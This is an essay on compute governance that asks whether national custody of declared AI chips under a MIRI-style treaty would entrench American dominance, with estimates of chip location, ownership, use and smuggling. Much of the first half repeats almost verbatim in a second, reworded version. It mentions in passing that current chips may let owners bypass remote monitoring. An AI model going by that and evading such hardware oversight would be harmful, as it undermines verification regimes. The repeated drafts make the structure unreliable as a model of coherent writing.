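# Would national custody of declared AI chips lock in today's distribution of computing power?

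## What does it mean for a state to keep control of its declared AI chips?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply the power, cooling and fast cabling needed for many chips to work on one job. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Compute is the capacity to do either. Because chips differ widely in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part.

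Some researchers want an international limit on the size of AI training runs. Inspectors would then have to check what large groups of chips are doing, and someone would have to keep custody of those chips. Under national custody, each state registers its large AI data centers with an international body and opens them to monitoring, but the facilities stay on its territory and under its physical and legal control. Critics object that this would lock in today's very unequal distribution of compute.

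### Why limit training, and why count chips

The most far-reaching case for a limit concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe before they build it. They add that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments do not tolerate a risk that high anywhere else.

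Other people have simpler reasons for considering a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found the letter's risks plausible but hard to measure, and warned that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. The public often worries about jobs, inequality or electricity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

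None of this is close to becoming a treaty. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

If governments did want a limit, chips would be the obvious place to apply it. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive, but a chip is a physical object. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes compute easier to place under verifiable controls than the other main inputs to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the standard description of compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. "Excludable" means that a supplier can refuse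 it to somebody.

AI chips are also easier to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms produce all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to its data center.

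Chips already in use are harder to locate, even when their owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of identified facilities, which covers only large and visible sites, accounted for just 15% of the total.

More fundamentally, a chip count is only a loose measure of what AI can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Their proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

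### The declared facility in the MIRI draft agreement

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, includes the full text of a model treaty. This draft agreement is a useful example because it is unusually specific about where chips must go. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

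Its Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper limit is low by industry standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Article V, which deals with custody, covers every set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find all such sets in its jurisdiction and bring them into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. It must also hand over a register that gives the location, type and number of the chips, how they are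 connected, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

The threshold of 16 H100s comes from a calculation of what an undeclared cluster could do. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At that speed, a cluster just under the threshold could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is required, in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where runs are forbidden. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a larger margin and mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, but smaller clusters are harder to find. They consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy; they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

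Article V would change very little in practice for the largest data centers. The buildings and chips stay where they are, under private ownership, and inspectors visit. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them over a network, as customers of cloud companies already do. A state may not scatter its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

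### Four things that "control" can mean

"National control" of a chip can mean control of the territory it stands on, ownership of the chip, physical access to it, or the power to switch it off. The MIRI draft treats these quite differently.

The simplest form of control is territorial. Article V does not require any chip to be moved abroad, so a state that hosts a data center when the agreement is signed still hosts it afterwards. This matters most if the agreement collapses, because the host's police and army could reach the chips whatever a treaty says about rights. Harack and colleagues compare a foreign-run facility to an embassy. Other people may guard it, but the host state can always seize it by force, and even in normal times it can limit which people and equipment go in.

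However, several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data center, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes. It distinguishes jurisdiction based on where a data center stands from jurisdiction based on the nationality of the company that operates it. The United States already acts on claims that reach beyond its territory. In November 2026, its Commerce Department issued a rule on sales of AI chips to third-party data centers abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also curbs Chinese customers' remote use of these chips (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). For American-supplied data centers in the Gulf, some commentators have suggested "data embassies", in which US law would govern data stored on foreign soil. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's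 AI Deals in the Gulf* found it unclear whether officials had taken up the idea.

The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", but "jurisdiction" is not among its twenty definitions. An American company's data center in Malaysia could plausibly fall under the jurisdiction of Malaysia, the United States, or both. Negotiators would have to decide which, and their choice would affect how many chips each country appears to have.

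Ownership stays with whoever has it now, usually a company. Scher and colleagues state that consolidation does not require governments to take ownership, though they mention that an American government which needed to seize chips could use eminent domain and pay compensation. Owners would lose some of the freedom that normally comes with property. They could not move chips without the inspectorate's approval or scrap them unobserved, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

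The state gives up much more control over physical access, because Article VII requires it to accept continuous on-site verification. This may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors may have some of the declared work rerun to check whether the results match. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and approve it in writing, so each country could in effect veto medium-sized training in the other's data centers.

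The operator still runs the machines, the state keeps its authority over the site, and inspectors do not take possession of anything. For facilities that bear on national security, Article VII allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues include this provision to make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, and admit that others may see it as unfair. It suits states with many sensitive data centers better than states with none.

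"National control" looks weakest, at least on paper, in the rules for switching chips off. If the inspectorate decides that it cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator must power them down, and inspectors verify that they stay off. Article VII also permits devices that would let the agreement's Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. A state subject to such a device would keep possession of its chips, but the Council could stop it from using them.

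But the Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Either power could therefore block an order to switch off its own chips, while Brazil or France could not. The veto would not fully protect them, because Article XII allows other states to respond to a suspected superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack. Even so, the United States and China would have a protection that every other state lacks, regardless of how many chips each country owns.

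The remote switch is also not ready. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring, and they expect robust on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might then take another one to two years if inspectors already track them. Until then, monitoring depends on people and cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if they had permission to enter.

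A competing plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, would go further. Published in July 2026, it would delay superintelligence to about 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. States would move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centers that the other side may audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that if the deal broke down, a state's rival could use kill switches to destroy compute built after the signing. An American data center with a Chinese kill switch would still be on American soil, but it would be odd to call it wholly under American control.

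National custody has two main alternatives. A state could keep some of its declared chips in another country, where it would risk losing them if it broke the agreement. Or several states could pool chips in facilities that an international institution runs.

### The objection that custody preserves the American lead

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. If every state declared its chips and kept them, the United States would keep its lead. In an open race, a country that is behind can at least hope to catch up by building faster. An agreement that also restrained the supply of new chips would remove that hope. Inspectors meant to prevent dangerous training would then also enforce the existing ranking, because they would have a list of every large cluster and a say over every transfer.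 The treaty would protect a lead that arose from markets and that markets might otherwise have eroded.

I have put the objection strongly because the properties of compute support it. Compute is easy to meter and withhold, so it is also easy to hoard. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that compute is therefore concentrated by default and rarely shared.

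## What does it mean for a state to keep control of its declared AI chips?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply the power, cooling and fast cabling that many chips need to work together on one job. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Compute is the capacity to do either. Because chips differ widely in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on numbers with a decimal part.

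Some researchers want an international limit on how large a training run may be. Inspectors would then have to check what large groups of chips are doing, and someone would have to hold the chips while they do. Under national custody, each state would register its large AI data centers with an international body and open them to monitoring, but the facilities would stay on its territory and under its physical and legal control. Critics object that this would lock in today's very unequal distribution of compute.

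### Why limit training, and why count chips

The most far-reaching case for a limit concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe before they build it. They add that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments do not tolerate a risk that high anywhere else.

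Other people favor a slowdown for simpler reasons. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed their letter and found the risks plausible but hard to measure. It also warned that slower progress could reduce growth and delay cures. The public often worries about jobs, inequality or electricity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

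None of this means that a treaty is coming soon. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

If governments did want a limit, chips would be the obvious place to apply it. A chip is a physical object, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that being physical makes compute easier to place under verifiable controls than the other main inputs to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the standard description of compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. "Excludable" means that a supplier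 can refuse it to somebody, which also matters for the critics' case.

The chips are also easier to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to its data center.

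Chips already in use are harder to track, because even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of identified facilities, which covers only large and visible sites, accounted for 15% of the total.

A deeper weakness is that the number of chips is only a rough guide to what AI can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. The same proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

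### The declared facility in the MIRI draft agreement

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, includes the full text of a model treaty. The MIRI draft is a useful example because it is unusually specific about where chips must go. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

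Its Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is low by industry standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models, but they could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Article V, on custody, covers every set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find all such clusters in its jurisdiction and bring them into facilities that it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. It must also submit a register listing the chips' location, type, number, interconnections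 and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

The limit of 16 H100s comes partly from a calculation of what a cheater could do with them. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 16 of them, running at half their peak speed, perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, someone with an undeclared cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, enough for a run that should have been monitored, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, enough for a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible tighter limit, but clusters this small would be hard to find. They consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy as well, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

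Article V would change very little for the largest data centers. The buildings and chips would stay where they are, under private ownership, and inspectors would come to them. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them over a network, as customers of cloud companies already do. A state may not scatter its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all. One suggested test is whether inspectors can reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

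### Four things that "control" can mean

"Control" of a chip can mean control of the territory it is on, ownership of it, physical access to it, or the power to switch it off. How much control a state would keep under the MIRI draft depends heavily on which of these is meant.

Territorial control is the simplest kind. Nothing in Article V moves chips abroad, so a state that hosts a data center when the agreement is signed still hosts it afterwards. This matters most if the agreement collapses. Harack and colleagues compare a foreign-run facility to an embassy, which other people may guard but the host state can always seize by force. They note that even in normal times, the host can limit which people and equipment go in. The host's police and army would be able to reach the chips whatever rights a treaty gave outsiders.

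A data center's location does not settle whose law applies to it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) distinguishes jurisdiction based on where a data center stands from jurisdiction based on its operator's nationality, and notes that several governments may claim the same facility. The United States already regulates the use of American chips abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargo and required licenses for five more countries. The rule also curbs China's remote access to chips in overseas data centers, as *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports. For American-supplied data centers in the Gulf, some commentators have suggested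 "data embassies", in which US law would govern data stored on foreign soil, but Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found it unclear whether officials had taken up the idea.

The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", but its twenty definitions do not include "jurisdiction". An American company's data center in Malaysia could plausibly fall under the jurisdiction of Malaysia, the United States, or both. Negotiators would have to decide which, and their decision would affect how many chips each country appears to have.

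The chips would still belong to their current owners, which for large data centers are usually companies. Scher and colleagues say that consolidation does not require governments to take ownership, though they mention that the American government could do so through eminent domain and pay compensation. Owners would lose some of the freedom that normally comes with property. They could not move chips without the inspectorate's approval or scrap them unobserved, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

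The state gives up much more control over physical access. Article VII requires it to accept continuous on-site verification, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors may have some of the declared work rerun to check that the results match. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so each of the two rivals could in effect veto medium-sized training in the other's data centers.

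The operator still runs the machines, though, and inspectors do not take possession of anything. For facilities that bear on national security, Article VII allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues include this provision to make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, and admit that others may see it as unfair. The provision suits states with many sensitive data centers better than states with none.

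National control looks weakest, at least on paper, in the rules for switching chips off. If the inspectorate decides that it cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator must power them down, and inspectors verify that they stay off. Article VII also permits devices that would let the agreement's Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. A state would still have custody of chips fitted with these devices, but the Council could stop it from using them.

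But the Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions, so either country could block an order to switch off its own chips, while Brazil or France could not. The two could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack, because Article XII allows states to respond in these ways to a suspected superintelligence project. Even so, the veto would give them a protection that other countries would lack however many chips they had.

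The remote switch is also not ready. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring. In 2025, they expected robust on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Engineers would then have to retrofit existing chips, which might take one to two more years if inspectors were already tracking them. Until then, monitoring depends on people and cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them into the data centers.

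Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, and a newer plan would give a rival country control of them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that, under the plan, the United States and China would move almost all existing chips to licensed data centers, which each side could audit in the other's country. If the deal broke down, the rival could destroy the compute added since the deal began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An American data center with a Chinese kill switch would still be on American soil, but it would be odd to call it wholly under American control.

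National custody has two main alternatives. A state could host some of its declared chips in another country, where it would risk losing them if it broke the agreement. Or several states could pool chips in facilities that an international institution runs.

### The objection that custody preserves the American lead

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil as of May 2025. If every state declared its chips and kept them, the United States would keep the largest share, even though the same rule applied to everyone. In an open race, a country that is behind can at least hope to catch up by building faster. If an agreement also restrained the supply of new chips, that country would lose this hope. The inspectors sent to prevent dangerous training would end up enforcing the ranking as well, since they would have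 a list of every large cluster and a say over every transfer. The treaty would then protect a lead that markets created and might otherwise have eroded.

This has some support in the nature of compute, which is easy to meter and withhold, and therefore easy to hoard. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats enclosure as the default for such a resource and pooling as the exception. Other countries also have recent grounds for suspicion. Washington's AI diffusion framework of January 2025, since rescinded, capped exports of compute to many countries and required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* interprets it as an attempt to preserve American dominance in training the most advanced models. A government that had been subject to those caps might well see a chip register as the same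 policy with inspections added.

American critics of a slowdown make the reverse complaint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense think tank, argues that China is behind in both models and hardware and so gains whenever everyone else slows down. Scher and colleagues list as one cost of their own plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The two complaints are compatible because they concern different leads. A training cap could wipe out the American lead in models while leaving the lead in chips intact.

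How far the objection holds depends on who controls the existing chips, who gets new ones, and what anyone may do with them. National custody largely leaves existing chips under the control of their present holders, but Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so today's holdings will not matter for long unless somebody replaces the chips. Custody of existing chips does not determine who gets new ones, and a treaty could combine it with generous growth for latecomers or with none. If no country may train above 10^24 FLOP, a country with three-quarters of the world's compute may not train a larger model than a country with a hundredth of it, though it could still run far more copies of the models it has.

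## Where are the world's AI chips, and who owns and uses them?

Nobody has a complete register of the world's AI chips. Researchers estimate who has what from sales reports, customs records, satellite images and court cases, and most figures in circulation come from one research group, Epoch AI. The word "has" is also ambiguous, because a chip may be in one country, owned by a company from another and rented by a company from a third.

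By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centers need time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million were in operation if the delay averages three months, or about 12 million if it averages six. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so the total leaves out chips from smaller firms such as China's Cambricon. The stock also roughly tripled during 2025, so a national share from early that year is a share of a much smaller total.

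Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, while many other sources use 16-bit speeds. On the 8-bit measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead, so it counts for about half as many H100-equivalents as it would if both chips were compared at 16 bits. Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that includes both. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. National shares on such an index might be rather different from those below.

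### By location

The best estimate of where AI chips are comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which found that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with data on Chinese production. This works because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Almost every advanced chip therefore crosses a border on its way to a data center and leaves a customs record.

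These percentages are based on several years of deliveries, so they include chips that have since failed. The American share of recent deliveries is higher than the cumulative share, at 78% for the first half of 2026 (何).

The same article reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. These figures imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, partly because American export controls have kept the fastest chips out of the legal market. The gap between China and the rest of the world looks smaller when measured by number of chips than by compute, so people can choose the measure that suits their argument.

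Customs records are unreliable for smuggled chips because smugglers falsify them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A researcher who relied on the Malaysian records would place the servers missing from them in the wrong country.

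Even honest records would leave some chips hard to classify. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. These chips are on Chinese soil, but nobody on the mainland can use them yet. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would equal roughly 3% of all compute sold by the end of 2025.

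An older estimate by Epoch AI gives China a larger share, 15% of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, compared with about three-quarters for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the catalogue of individual sites used for the estimate. The catalogue lists each site's likely chips, owner and power supply, with links to the press releases or news stories used as sources.

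The catalogue covers only 10–20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an unofficial website that compares the two countries. Companies that like publicity are probably overrepresented, and Chinese operators have good reasons to avoid it. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason.

The two estimates use very different methods, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China's share fell. The customs estimate deserves more weight because it tries to cover all chips, not just those at known sites. Repetitions of the older figures shouldn't count as fresh evidence. The Federal Reserve charts use Epoch AI's data, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) also cites Epoch AI for a split of about 70% to 15%. The Carnegie Endowment's figure of almost three-quarters for the same month, given in *The Compute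 Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), appears to come from the same data.

Tao reports that Chinese officials put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025. That is 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. This is close to the amount that Epoch AI thinks China obtained legally, which lends the estimates some support, but officials may not have counted the same kinds of chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to add up every chip that China could have obtained, and separately to estimate how many it would need to train and run its known models. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered.

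### By owner

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the five American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

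The researchers estimate these figures by dividing the chips sold among buyers, using company accounts, remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. Where they are unsure, they run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the middle result. For Google's TPUs, for example, the 90% range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI treats the company that seems to control the chips as their owner, even when outside investors own part of the data center or lenders have a claim on it. The Chinese category covers companies based in mainland China and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. A sizeable minority of the world's compute belongs to "other" owners, including smaller cloud companies.

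*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that cloud providers headquartered in the United States hold around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80%. The often-quoted 71% is a minimum for American ownership because it covers only five companies and omits smaller cloud providers.

Smuggling could explain most of the gap between the 10% of the world's AI compute that is in China and the roughly 5% that Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Its central estimate of smuggled compute is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or about 3% of the world total. Adding these to the legal stock of a little over a million gives China around 9%. The figures don't cover exactly the same periods, so the closeness of 9% to 10% may be partly luck.

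### By user

Many of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Large owners also rent from one another. Meta has signed cloud contracts with Google, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. For part of a planned data center in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases the site, Microsoft leases it from Oracle, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft, according to the notes in Epoch AI's cluster catalogue.

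Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American AI developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. OpenAI was using the most, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with 0.62 million. OpenAI's figure is relatively reliable because the company disclosed how much electric power its data centers could draw, 1.9 gigawatts, which researchers could use to estimate the number of chips. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

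The five total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million were in operation and about half if only 12 million were. The rest goes to smaller developers, to openly available models, and to work such as choosing which advertisements or videos to show people.

No comparable figure exists for Chinese users. Chinese companies use chips they own, smuggled chips, and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that American export controls generally permitted such rentals, though the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 now curbs them. China's share by user must be larger than its share of legal ownership, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that cloud providers do not publish the amount rented, so nobody outside those companies can say how much larger.

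It isn't obvious who counts as a chip's user. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure that secures the American lead in chips also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil, the user could be the cloud company, the customer, or perhaps the Chinese developer, who may never touch the machine. A rule that allotted compute by user would have to specify which of them counts.

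### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

China's share of the world's AI compute is nearer 7% or 14% depending on how many chips have been smuggled into the country. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled in.

The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first listed every known allegation that somebody had diverted chips from a legitimate buyer. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

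The researchers then estimated sales inside China, where selling such chips is legal and journalists had found dozens of dealers. They multiplied plausible ranges for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) and the chips each sold a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. They combined this estimate with the one based on diversion cases, giving more weight to the latter.

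Some of this evidence is thin. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute on the diversion list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but in the indictment they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. The assumed detection rate affects the answer more than anything else, and it is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

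Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But that estimate built on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used part of the same model, so the three estimates are not fully independent.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher because it measures capacity in H100 equivalents, and about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer models that each have more computing capacity than one H100.

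This problem would affect a treaty register. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the largest AI data center in the world contains. If China left that much computing power out of its declaration, inspectors could not catch the omission by comparing the declaration with today's estimates. China would also have a reason to leave out smuggled chips, since a list of serial numbers could help American prosecutors find out who sold them.

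### The largest American site and a large Chinese one

National totals can hide the size of individual sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the few Chinese sites that outsiders have estimated in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

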